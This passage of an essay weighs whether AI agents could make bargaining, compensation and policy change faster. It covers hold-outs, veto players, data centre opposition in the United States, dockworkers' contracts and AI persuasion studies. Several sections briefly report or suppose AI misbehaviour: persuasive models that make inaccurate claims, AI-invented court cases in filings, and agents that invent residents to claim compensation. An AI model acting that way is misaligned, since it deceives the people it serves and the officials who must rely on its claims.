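The city's agent could first search property and tenancy records for everyone the work would affect, including tenants whom a letter to the landlord would miss. It would then ask each household's agent how much they would lose from the work. One resident might work nights and need quiet mornings, while a shop might lose customers if the crew blocked its door on a Saturday. By rearranging the work, the agents might reduce the average loss from 1 to 0.70, which would create another 15 of value before anyone received any money.

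To enforce the deal, the city could put the compensation in escrow, where a third party such as a bank holds it until both sides have met the conditions. The bank might release 1.20 to each household when work begins, and another 0.05 for every day the road stays closed after the agreed date. Cameras or the contractor's records could show when the road reopened. Residents would not have to sue the city over a few hundred dollars.

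This would be a great improvement on most roadworks, and much of it looks possible with the AI of late 2026. But the example assumes that the city knows what each household would lose, that no household tries to take more than its share, and that everyone trusts the city to pay.

### What people keep to themselves

People often hide the terms they would accept. Gresik and Satterthwaite (1989), in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, describe a seller who would accept anything above $48 and a buyer who would pay up to $52. If both knew these figures, a mediator could suggest $50 and they would agree. But if the buyer thinks the seller might take as little as $25, and the seller thinks the buyer might pay as much as $75, both may hold out for a better price until the deal fails.

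Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can fully solve this problem under fairly general conditions. The conditions are that the buyer and seller each know only their own value for the object, either can walk away, nobody outside the deal subsidises it, and it is uncertain whether the buyer values the object more than the seller does. Every procedure will then sometimes miss a deal that would have benefited both.

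In the standard example, each person's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If they traded whenever the buyer's value was higher than the seller's, the average gain would be 1/6, counting cases with no trade as zero. Under the best possible procedure, they trade only when the buyer's value is at least 1/4 higher, and the average gain is 9/64, or about 84 percent of 1/6.

A simple game achieves this result. The buyer and seller each name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. To get a better deal, the seller asks for more than the item is worth to them and the buyer offers less. A seller who values the item at 0.50 asks for 0.58, and a buyer who values it at 0.60 offers only 0.48, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.10. If the buyer values it at 0.80, the offer rises to 0.62 and they trade at 0.60.

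Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, calculate how well a buyer and a seller would do if they couldn't haggle and could only accept or refuse a fixed price of 1/2. Myerson and Satterthwaite also work out what happens if a broker controls the trade and sets the terms to maximise its own profit.

| Procedure | When they trade | Average gain | Share of the possible gain |
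|---|---|---|---|
| Both always tell the truth | The buyer's value is higher | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best possible bargaining | The buyer's value is at least 1/4 higher | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | The buyer's value is above 1/2 and the seller's is below | 1/8 | 75% |
| Broker maximising its profit | The buyer's value is at least 1/2 higher | 1/12 | 50% |

In this example, even the best bargaining gains only 9 percentage points over a fixed price. The last row shows why it matters who owns the agents. If one company controlled all the bargaining and charged whatever earned it the most, half of the possible gain would be lost, and the company would take half of the rest.

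Making both agents smarter doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that people bargain as well as their interests and information allow. AI could help by changing the theorem's other conditions. One is that people can't prove their values, according to the Ohio State University lecture notes *Myerson and Satterthwaite, "Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading"*. A shop that says roadworks will cost it $3,000 could let an AI inspect its accounts and tell the city only the expected loss. If the shop refused, people would suspect that its loss was small. But no inspection can show how much a retired couple would mind three weeks of drilling.

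Verifying households' losses could make an enormous difference to whether the water main gets built. The city can afford to pay 100 in total, or an average of 2 for each of the 50 households. If everyone knows that no household would lose more than 1.50, the city can offer each one 1.75 without needing to know its exact loss. But suppose each loss is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 3. Losses would then total about 75 on average, so the main would still usually be worth building. If the city offered every household 2, each would have a two-in-three chance of accepting, and the chance that all 50 accepted would be about 1 in 640 million. If the city could verify each loss, it could usually pay every household enough and still come out ahead.

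People could also agree to a procedure before they know what they stand to gain or lose. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention an earlier scheme, by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, that captures the whole gain without a subsidy. But some people, once they know what the outcome is worth to them, would expect to lose from taking part. A city's residents might accept such a scheme years before anyone knew which streets the city would dig up. AI could run the scheme and explain it to them, but the scheme would work only if residents couldn't leave after learning that their own street would be dug up.

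### The last household to sign

Hold-outs can block a deal even when nobody has any secrets. Suppose everyone knows that a project is worth 100 to the city, that all 50 households must sign, and that each would lose exactly 1. If 49 have signed for 1 each, the last can demand up to 51 before the city is better off giving up. If the city has already paid the others and can't get its money back, the last household can demand up to 100. Every household would therefore like to sign last.

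An AI could easily draft 50 contracts that take effect only if everybody signs, which would protect the city from paying 49 households for nothing. It could also send every household the same offer of 1.20, open for one day. A household that believed this was the final offer would accept it. But if the offer failed, the city would gain by offering 1.50, and the households know this. The city could program its agent never to raise an offer, but the council could change the program.

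Krier suggests that neighbours form a "bargaining club". Each household would privately tell the software the least it would accept, and the software would combine the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Every household would receive the same price. He argues that people would have no reason to exaggerate, because exaggerating could make the deal fail and would not increase their payment.

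This seems too optimistic if everyone has to agree. The common price then has to satisfy the household with the highest minimum, so that household can raise the price by exaggerating. If 49 households ask for 1 and one exaggerates and asks for 1.90, the total comes to 95, which the city still accepts, and every household gets 1.90 instead of 1. The deal would have failed if that household had asked for more than 2, but an AI agent might be good at guessing that limit.

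Krier also proposes a fee for people who repeatedly demand extreme prices. They would regularly pay a percentage of whatever they claimed, so at 5 percent a year, a household that demanded 51 would owe 2.55. Groups that blocked a project might also have to compensate everyone who would have benefited from it. These rules could deter hold-outs, but they would also charge people who truly valued their homes as much as they claimed. A voluntary club can't charge people who don't join, so a legislature would have to impose the fee.

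Governments already have a blunter solution. They can take the land or the right of way and pay the owner an officially assessed price. AI could make these assessments quicker and perhaps fairer, but only where the law already lets governments override a refusal.

AI could do more by finding alternatives. If the main could run down either of two streets, the city would switch to the other if a household on one demanded 51. Planning two routes used to require paying for two sets of surveys and negotiations, and AI could make the second set cheap. Gresik and Satterthwaite show that competition also reduces the harm from private information. In a market where each person buys or sells one item, losses under the best procedure fall almost in proportion to the square of the number of traders. Once the market is large, ten times as many traders would cut the share lost nearly a hundredfold. This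 doesn't apply to a single street where all 50 households have to agree, because each additional household is another that could refuse.

Buyers sometimes avoid hold-outs by hiding what they are doing, as Disney did when it bought land for Walt Disney World anonymously. AI agents could make such purchases easier to organise, though the sellers' agents would be looking for signs of them. A city generally has to announce its plans, so it couldn't use this method.

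### Promises a city can break

Households also have to believe that the city will pay. Suppose it can't afford compensation now and instead offers each household 0.20 off its water bill every year for eight years, a total of 1.60, which is more than the loss of 1. Once the pipe is in the ground, the city no longer needs the households' consent. If there is a 20 percent chance each year that the council cancels the discount for good, a household can expect to receive only about 0.67, so it should refuse.

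The city could offset this risk by promising a bigger discount. The discount would have to be about 0.30 a year to be worth 1 on average. If the city kept its promise for all eight years, it would pay the street 120 for a water main worth 100. A council that meant to keep the promise would therefore lose money, but one that expected to break it could still be willing to sign.

Escrow solves the problem when the city can put up the money at the start. AI could make escrow cheap enough for small payments and watch for any breach, but it couldn't force a city that has stopped paying to resume. Escrow also can't secure many important promises, such as a promise to keep water affordable for the poor, which Hyderabad's residents had little reason to believe.

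The problem is worst when the government that makes the promise can also change the law. Krier cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that people with political power can't credibly promise not to abuse it later, because no higher authority can enforce the deal. Krier hopes that public records of every agreement, automated audits and faster resolution of disputes would make breaking promises bring heavier consequences. This would help where voters punish dishonest governments and courts can rule against them, but elsewhere AI would mostly produce better evidence that the government had broken its word.

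### Can a machine find common ground?

The best-known experiments on AI and agreement tested whether AI could help groups find a shared statement of opinion, a more modest goal than a deal. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, which was tested with 5,734 people in Britain. Small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system used these predictions to hold a simulated election and showed the group the leading statements. People then ranked those statements, wrote criticisms of the winner and received revised versions. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

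To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to act as mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group liked their statement best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105 for the humans', but people still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would do better than an experienced diplomat.

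In three further sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original one 64 to 68 percent of the time. Their opinions also moved closer together, which didn't happen when people only read one another's views. A virtual citizens' assembly representative of the British population produced similar results. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, the machine's statements represented the majority's position better than the human mediators' statements did, with no significant difference in how well they included the minority's position.

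The system used a language model from 2022, so a current one could probably write better statements. A more serious limitation is that participants had nothing to lose by agreeing. A resident can endorse a statement that the city needs clean water and still refuse to let the city dig up the street. The researchers suggest using the method in contract negotiations, but say that participants have to contribute in good faith. People with money at stake have less reason to do that.

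The machine also avoided the hardest part of compensation, which is finding out how much each person minds. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that the machine uses people's rankings rather than the strength of their preferences, partly because people could gain influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel. But the city can't set a price from rankings alone. It needs to know how much each household minds, and households have reason to exaggerate that.

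Mediation could still save time where people mostly want to be heard. The 2026 paper describes an American consultation on how to allocate donor kidneys. Patients and doctors widely praised the result, but the process took 20 years. The Habermas Machine writes a statement in seconds rather than the several minutes human mediators need, which would hardly shorten a 20-year process. But a machine that could combine thousands of opinions at once might allow far more people to take part in each round and reduce the number of rounds.

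People would still have to read the drafts and respond. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the remaining limit on AI mediation, and explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This saves time but loses some of the value of the original experiment, in which participants changed their own minds. Residents may not feel bound by a compromise that an agent accepted for them. Volpe, as summarised in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself.

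*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu et al., 2025) tested language models that bargained with one another on behalf of buyers and sellers of consumer goods. Some models got much better deals for their users than others, and agents sometimes overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. Newer models presumably make fewer such mistakes, but differences between agents could persist. A commenter on Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute's site worried that rich people would have better agents and could use them to cheat everyone else. Krier expects good agents to become cheap, and proposes public vouchers for people who can't afford one.

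### When everyone can haggle

Easier bargaining also creates problems. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to reduce transaction costs dramatically, but warn of congestion. For example, a job applicant gains from having AI write a tailored letter to every employer, but when all applicants do this, employers receive so many letters that they struggle to find the right person. Employers also learn less from each letter, because writing one no longer shows that the applicant is especially interested.

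The same could happen on the street with the water main. Today, residents show that an issue matters to them by spending an evening at a planning meeting. If every household's agent automatically objected to every project, the city couldn't tell which objections were serious. Agents might also invent residents to claim extra compensation, so the city would have to check who lives where. Shahidi and colleagues discuss digital identities that prove someone is a real and unique person, though these would work well only if most people had one.

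Negotiations could even last longer. People usually settle partly because they are tired of arguing and have other things to do. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an AI agent's time costs almost nothing, so it can start bargaining earlier, continue for longer and hold many negotiations at once. If each of the 50 agents made one counter-offer a minute, the city would receive 24,000 in an eight-hour day. The city's agent could read them all, but if one in a thousand needed a councillor's approval, councillors would have to make 24 decisions a day about a single street.

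A city could set a deadline, limit each household to three counter-offers, or charge a small deposit and return it when the household settles. Shahidi and colleagues expect online platforms to bring back barriers like these to discourage spam. A deposit large enough to discourage a wealthy household from letting its agent prolong the talks might keep a poorer one from bargaining at all.

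## Can people who stand to lose still stop a change?

Some people would refuse a change on any terms the other side could offer. Better bargaining can't win them over, so the outcome depends on how much power they have. Two theories explain how such people block policies. In one, the rules give them a veto. In the other, they govern the country and expect to lose their position if the economy progresses.

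### Three vetoes on one line

The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. A president, a legislative chamber or a party in a coalition government can be one. He argues that policy becomes harder to change when there are more veto players, when their positions are further apart, and when each is more united internally.

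Suppose a city charges households $10 a month for water, and the mayor, the council and the finance minister must all approve a new charge. The mayor's ideal charge is $14, the council's is $20 and the minister's is $30. Each accepts any charge at least as close to their ideal as $10 is. The mayor accepts anything up to $18, which is as far above $14 as $10 is below it. The council would go up to $30 and the minister up to $50, so $18 is the most that all three will approve.

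| Situation | Ideal charges | Charge now | Charges everyone accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three players above | $14, $20, $30 | $10 | $10 to $18 |
| A fourth player joins, between the others | $14, $17, $20, $30 | $10 | $10 to $18 |
| A fourth player joins who wants little change | $11, $14, $20, $30 | $10 | $10 to $12 |
| Three players who want similar things | $18, $20, $22 | $10 | $10 to $26 |
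| The original three, with a higher charge now | $14, $20, $30 | $16 | Only $16 |

An extra veto player makes no difference if their position lies between those of the others. In the last row nothing can change, because the mayor wants a lower charge and the other two want a higher one. If a new water system required $25 a month, only the three players who want similar things would approve it.

An AI that knew everyone's ideal charge could suggest $18 on the first day and save a year of talks. But it couldn't get the original mayor to accept $25, even if she knew exactly what the money would buy, because she would rather keep the charge at $10.

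But she might want $14 because she wrongly thinks poor households would stop paying above that. A good forecast might then change her mind and widen the range of possible deals. If instead she wants $14 because voters would remove her at $20, an accurate forecast would give her another reason to refuse.

Tsebelis tested the theory in 1999 on Western European laws about working hours and conditions. He found that governments whose parties were further apart ideologically passed fewer important laws. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, warns that researchers often struggle to identify the real veto players, compare different kinds of them, and find out what they want. These problems are serious because a researcher who picks the veto players after seeing the result can make the theory fit almost any outcome.

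### Rulers who fear growth

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) ask in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* why a ruler would block a technology that makes the country richer. A richer country gives a ruler more to tax, but new technology can also weaken the advantages that keep the ruler in office. They call this threat the political replacement effect.

Suppose a ruler collects 100 a year while in power, and a new technology would raise this to 120. The chances below are invented.

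| Ruler's position | Chance of keeping power if the ruler blocks | Chance if the ruler allows | Expected income: block | Expected income: allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly entrenched | 99% | 98% | 99 | 118 |
| In power but vulnerable | 90% | 60% | 90 | 72 |
| Facing strong rivals | 40% | 50% | 40 | 60 |

Rulers gain from blocking change only when they are vulnerable but have no strong rivals. Entrenched rulers have little to fear from change, and rulers with strong rivals are more likely to lose power if they block it. Acemoglu and Robinson also conclude that rulers rarely block development when political competition is either very weak or very strong.

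One of their historical examples is Francis I of Austria, who understood what railways were for but opposed them in the early nineteenth century because he feared they would bring revolution. A very capable AI would give a ruler like him better forecasts of which reforms were dangerous to him. He might then allow clean water and faster trains but block independent courts. That would be better for his subjects than blocking everything, but the reforms he still blocked might be the ones that mattered most.

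### Data centres on the ballot

Data centres in the United States are also a good test of these theories, because their developers have both money and good AI. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) gives figures up to 2025 from the research service Heatmap Pro. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) cover the first half of 2026. Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) reports the latest count, from the climate company Relae.

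| Period | What local opposition did | Projects | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Cancelled | 2 | | Gizmodo |
| 2024 | Cancelled | 6 | | Gizmodo |
| 2025 | Cancelled | At least 25 | 4.7 gigawatts | Gizmodo |
| January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
| April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion | TechSpot |
| July to September 2026 | Stopped | 16, up from 7 a year earlier | $64 billion | Johnson |

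These figures don't form a single series, because a delayed project may still go ahead. Of the 16 projects in the last row, local governments formally rejected seven and used zoning bans against four, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*).

Many places have also imposed moratoria, or temporary bans. Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you* that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. New York introduced the first statewide moratorium on very large data centres in July.

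Local moratoria in the United States have delayed only a small share of the data centres planned in the areas they cover. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* describes an October audit by the research firm SemiAnalysis. About 21 gigawatts of planned data centres were in areas with moratoria, but the firm expected delays to only 2.3 gigawatts. Most of the bans did not apply to the site, the permit or the period that would have affected a project. The audit left out a freeze on permits in Texas.

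The effect may grow, because much of the current construction began before the opposition. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) found in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, also from SemiAnalysis, that builders had already started on about three quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the top 20 states. They expect another 62 gigawatts nationally in 2028, and developers hadn't broken ground on most of it. Texas accounts for close to 30 percent of that.

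In the midterm elections on 3 November 2026, voters decided directly on local data centre measures. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 41 such measures and reports that all but one went against data centres. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, uses a wider count of 47 measures, again with one exception, and finds that 73 percent of about 260,000 votes favoured restrictions. In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council had rezoned about 546 acres for data centres in February. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote, and about 80 percent of voters chose to overturn the rezoning, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

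Communities that hold such votes are probably more hostile to data centres than most. But opposition extends beyond them. In a Gallup survey in March, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own area. Some of the measures also give more people the power to block projects. One in Wisconsin requires voters' approval for any development that costs more than $450 million.

It is less clear whether data centres decided who won office. Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) reports an analysis by the group Humans First. The swing could have had other causes, so it is evidence that the projects mattered only if it was larger than the swing in similar counties without them. Heatmap's *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) concludes that the issue probably didn't flip many votes, and Lundry thinks voters were mainly angry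 about their bills. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but people can name several major factors and still vote for their usual party.

Politicians may respond to the fear of losing votes even if few votes move. In 2015, the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, signed a law that gave large data centres a 20-year tax exemption. On 21 September 2026, with an election approaching, he told the state's environmental agency to issue them no permits until officials had reviewed their use of power and water. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that some construction permits still went through the agency's automated filing system, and that when campaigners noticed, the agency suspended 17 approvals, shut the system down and made developers apply on paper.

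Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa. Ten days later, his office told the agency that the grid operator had finished gathering information, and permits resumed by 16 November, although the operator didn't plan to publish its findings until 10 December. Officials would presumably have waited a few more weeks if they had mainly been waiting for those findings.

Texas also complicates Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that strong political competition discourages rulers from blocking change. Competition seems to have encouraged blocking here, because many voters expected the data centres to raise their bills and make water scarcer. A ruler who fears losing office has reason to follow public opinion, whether that means allowing a change or blocking it.

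Hinojosa takes office on 19 January. Foxhall (2026) reports in *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* that she has called for a moratorium until the legislature passes "real protections". Her proposals include ending subsidies and guaranteeing that households won't pay more for power or water. Barkin and colleagues worry much less about conditions like these than about pauses. A developer can meet conditions by redesigning a cooling system or paying for a grid upgrade, and AI could help with both, but neither helps if the state has stopped issuing permits.

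### The dockworkers' contract

Organised workers can block automation without help from voters. In October 2024 about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association stopped work for three days at ports from Maine to Texas, partly over automation. Their new contract, which runs until 2030, keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and protects jobs when ports bring in partly automated equipment.

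The technology to automate American ports already existed in 1993, when Rotterdam opened a terminal with driverless vehicles and automated cranes. But the ban may have held American ports back less than it seems. The International Transport Forum found in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones.

The dockworkers had a stronger position than most opponents of data centres. Developers can often build a data centre elsewhere, but shipping lines have to unload at a port. A few thousand workers at a port can stop trade worth billions of dollars, and they act through one union that can make a deal and keep it. The towns that voted on data centres have nobody who can bargain for all of them.

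On the West Coast, a different dockworkers' union gave up its veto over new machines for money. In 1960 employers agreed to pay about $29 million over five and a half years into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed wages, and the union let them bring in machines much more freely. The employers were willing to pay because they expected to save more than that, and the union's members could see what they would get.

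### Can AI talk people round?

An AI might also change what opponents want. The largest experiment so far is Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which involved nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model trying to persuade them, and rated it again. When the researchers combined the most persuasive methods, the average person moved by about 16 points more than a control group, and those who had disagreed at the start moved by about 26.

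Conversation with a model worked 41 to 52 percent better than a written message from the same model. Between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained after a month.

The researchers also tested what made a model persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. Extra training for persuasion and telling the model to fill its answers with facts and evidence both helped much more. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive version, about 30 percent of the claims that could be checked were inaccurate.

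AI models changed voters' views less when they discussed a candidate the voters already knew well. Hause Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), ran experiments before three national elections. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, the models moved voters who opposed their candidate by around 10 points.

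These are large effects for a short conversation, and today's models are probably more persuasive. But someone who moves from 20 to 36 on a 100-point scale still opposes the idea and may still vote against it. The researchers also paid people to take part, whereas voters can close the chat. Zhongren Chen and colleagues tried to allow for this in 2025 by including the cost of reaching people. They estimated that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with about $100 for ordinary methods. But they also estimated that ordinary methods were much easier to scale up.

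Opponents also campaign, and close to an election they may cancel out most of a campaign's effect. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign visits, calls and mail in American general elections. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero.

In Lundry's count, the median vote in favour of restricting data centres was about 77 percent. If a developer persuaded a fifth of those voters to talk to an AI, and one in ten of those who did changed their vote, support for restrictions would fall to 75.5 percent. To win, the developer would have to convert more than a third of all the voters who favoured restrictions. The same campaign could just about reverse a vote of 51 to 49, so AI persuasion seems much more likely to decide close contests than to overcome broad opposition.

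None of these experiments tested people with a large personal stake. A dockworker who expects to lose his job may agree with everything an AI tells him about productivity and still vote to strike.

### Can the winners pay the losers?

If AI makes the economy much richer, the winners should be able to offer the losers far more than they can today. The 16 data centres that Relae counted were worth $4 billion each on average. One percent of that would give 20,000 households $2,000 each, and a more profitable project could pay several times as much. A company that uses AI to find cheap power or save a year of construction has more to share.

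Offering people money to accept a change has not worked well so far. Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports that President Trump's "data center dividend" appears to have backfired. Something similar happened in Switzerland in 1993, when the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a possible site whether they would accept a nuclear waste store. About 51 percent said yes, but support fell to about 25 percent when the offer included a generous yearly payment. Residents who had been willing to accept the store as a public duty apparently didn't want to accept it for money.

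Compensation can work, since the West Coast dockworkers accepted it. They already thought of what they were giving up in terms of money, and the employers put the payments into a fund and couldn't easily take them back. Residents who worry about their children's lungs, however, may see an offer of money as a bribe or as evidence that the danger is real.

Many of the gains from AI will go to companies and customers far from the people who lose, so a government may need to tax the winners before it can compensate the losers. The winners may have veto players of their own, who could block the tax.

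A ruler who fears losing power is even harder to compensate, because once he has left office he can't make anyone keep a promise of a pension or immunity from prosecution.

### Opponents have AI too

Residents who once needed a lawyer to fight a project can now get much of that help cheaply. In November 2025 the *Guardian* reported on Objector, a British service that charged £45 to examine a planning application, find grounds for objection and draft a letter. A competing service charged £99. One planning lawyer had already seen AI-written objections that cited nonexistent court cases.

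People used software to flood public consultations before language models could write well. When the US communications regulator asked for comments on its internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced about 8.5 million of them, and one college student had sent 7.7 million supporting the other side.

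Many of those comments were easy to spot because they repeated the same phrases. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early language model to write 1,001 different comments on a proposed change to health insurance for the poor in Idaho. They made up more than half of the comments the government received, and people Weiss tested could not tell them from human ones. Weiss told the officials what he had done and withdrew his comments.

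More recently, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that a campaign in Southern California used an AI-powered platform to send more than 20,000 comments against limits on gas heaters. The regional air board rejected the limits 7 to 5 in June 2025. Nobody can say whether the comments changed a vote, since businesses and many residents really did oppose the limits.

More people are also suing without a lawyer. Anand Shah and Joshua Levy examined US federal court records in 2026 and found that, excluding cases brought by prisoners, the share of civil cases filed by people without lawyers rose from about 11 percent, where it had been for many years, to nearly 17 percent by 2025. The timing suggests that AI contributed but doesn't prove it. Some of these litigants do well, such as a tenant in Long Beach, California, who used ChatGPT to help overturn her eviction. Others have embarrassed themselves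 by submitting material that AI invented. By early 2026, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than a thousand cases worldwide in which courts had dealt with such material.

Cheap drafting doesn't help both sides equally. The developer of a $4 billion data centre already has lawyers, so saving on documents hardly affects its plans. A residents' group with $500 may go from having no legal argument to having several. For small projects, cheap drafting may help the builder more than the opponents. A family that wants to build a flat above its garage might previously have given up because of the paperwork, while the neighbours could always write a letter of objection for free.

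An opponent also needs to win on only one argument. Suppose there are ten legal grounds for overturning a permit, each with an independent 5 percent chance of success. A group that can afford to argue only two of them wins about 10 percent of the time. If AI lets it argue all ten, it wins about 40 percent of the time.

The builder can use AI to look for the same flaws before applying. If this halves each ground's chance of success, the group still wins 22 percent of the time, more than twice as often as before. The builder would have to cut each chance from 5 percent to about 1 percent to be as safe as it was at the start. That may be possible when the flaws are missing surveys or careless reasoning, but it is much harder when the law is vague.

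The effect of objections also depends on how officials handle them. Suppose a planning officer spends ten minutes on each letter. Forty letters take less than a day, but 2,000 take about nine weeks. A sorting tool like Consult might reduce the 2,000 letters to 30 different points, which the officer could consider in one week. British planning officers are supposed to weigh the arguments, not the number of letters, so sorting them this way loses little. Elected councillors, however, may care a lot about the number.

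An objection that fails can still achieve its purpose by delaying a project. A builder pays interest on a loan while a court considers the case, and a data centre that opens a year late may contain outdated chips. Cheap drafting therefore helps builders most where officials have firm deadlines and can quickly dismiss weak objections. It helps opponents most where the authorities must answer every objection separately and construction has to stop in the meantime.

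### When is blocking worth having?

Some opponents of data centres have good reasons. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) connects the November votes to utility costs, pollution and a years-long fight by Black environmental organisers. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026), published by Relae under its former name, Carbon Direct, examines 46 cancelled, stalled or withdrawn projects and the concerns of people nearby. If residents force a developer to use cleaner power or pay for its own grid connection, they benefit from the delay.

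A veto could be worth keeping even if most of the projects it blocked were good. Suppose a town blocks ten projects. Seven would each have brought $10 million in benefits, and three would each have done $30 million of harm. The town has given up $70 million of benefits and avoided $90 million of harm, so it is $20 million better off than if it had approved all ten. It would do better still if AI helped it identify the three harmful projects, provided residents trusted the analysis.

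A refusal that at first looked like a delay over paperwork kept thalidomide off the US market. In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it there as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the FDA, thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and kept asking for more, while the company resubmitted its application six times and complained to her superiors. Early in 1961 she read a report in a British medical journal that linked the drug to nerve damage, and she asked the company to show that it was safe in pregnancy. By the time the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide that November, it had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, nearly all of them outside the United States. AI might have helped the company get approval sooner by writing better applications, but it might also have helped Kelsey find the warning earlier by searching medical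 journals.

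## When has change been fast, and could AI go around slow institutions?

Governments have occasionally made changes in months or years that usually take decades. If knowledge was the scarce input in those cases, AI could make such speed common. If the scarce inputs were money, authority or consent, AI would have to supply them or do without them.

### Ninety-six thousand warplanes

American factories built 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*. A broader count puts the 1939 figure at 2,141. By either count, output more than doubled each year on average.

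In May 1940 President Roosevelt asked for 50,000 planes a year. A hundred days later the military had ordered only 343, because Congress was still debating how to treat the manufacturers' profits and taxes. The government then suspended a limit on profits, let firms write off new factories over five years instead of 20, and paid for most of the factories itself. By the end of the war it owned about 90 percent of the country's capacity to make aircraft.

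After the attack on Pearl Harbor, a law expanding the president's powers went from introduction to signature in three days. The War Production Board, created in January 1942, rationed materials and banned non-essential production. Car makers stopped building civilian cars that February. Yet government bodies and special interests kept clashing until the war ended, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

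Knowledge was surprisingly scarce. When Ford prepared to build the B-24 bomber, it found drawings for only about 80 percent of the plane, and it turned the original 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000 that inexperienced workers could follow. Engineers spent roughly two million hours improving another bomber, the B-25. AI could have done much of this work very quickly. But the main shortage moved from factories and machine tools to materials and then to workers, and better drawings would have helped less with shortages of materials and workers. Production took four years to peak, despite almost unlimited money and authority.

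According to official figures, total American output nearly doubled between 1939 and 1944, growing about 14 percent a year. Fukuyama doubts that AI will bring growth in this range, but a large economy has grown that fast before. Millions of Americans were unemployed in 1939, though, and much of the extra output was weapons. That growth would be harder to repeat in an economy that already employs nearly everyone.

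Other emergencies have had similar results on a smaller scale. *Engines of Power* (2021), a study of how technologies such as electricity change warfare, reports that Britain had 154 aeroplanes when the First World War began and was making 30,000 a year by the end. During the COVID pandemic, a Ford parts plant in Michigan went from making no ventilators to 50,000 within five months, according to *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025). In both cases, a government had promised to buy the output, and the factories, or similar ones, already existed.

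### Countries with a model to copy

Japan's economy grew by nearly 10 percent a year from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, and China's grew about as fast for three decades after 1978. At 10 percent a year, an economy doubles in about seven years and becomes 17 times as large in 30 years.

In a 1995 study of Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, the economist Alwyn Young found that most of their rapid growth came from more workers, better education and more machinery. Productivity outside agriculture rose by only 0.2 to 2.3 percent a year. The four needed a great deal of knowledge, but they could buy or copy it from richer countries. Other poor countries could have bought the same machines, but most grew far more slowly. The fast growers also had high savings, access to export markets and governments that could override powerful groups. In Japan, for example, a land reform under the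 American occupation forced landlords to sell, and the share of farmland worked by tenants fell from nearly half to about a tenth in a few years.

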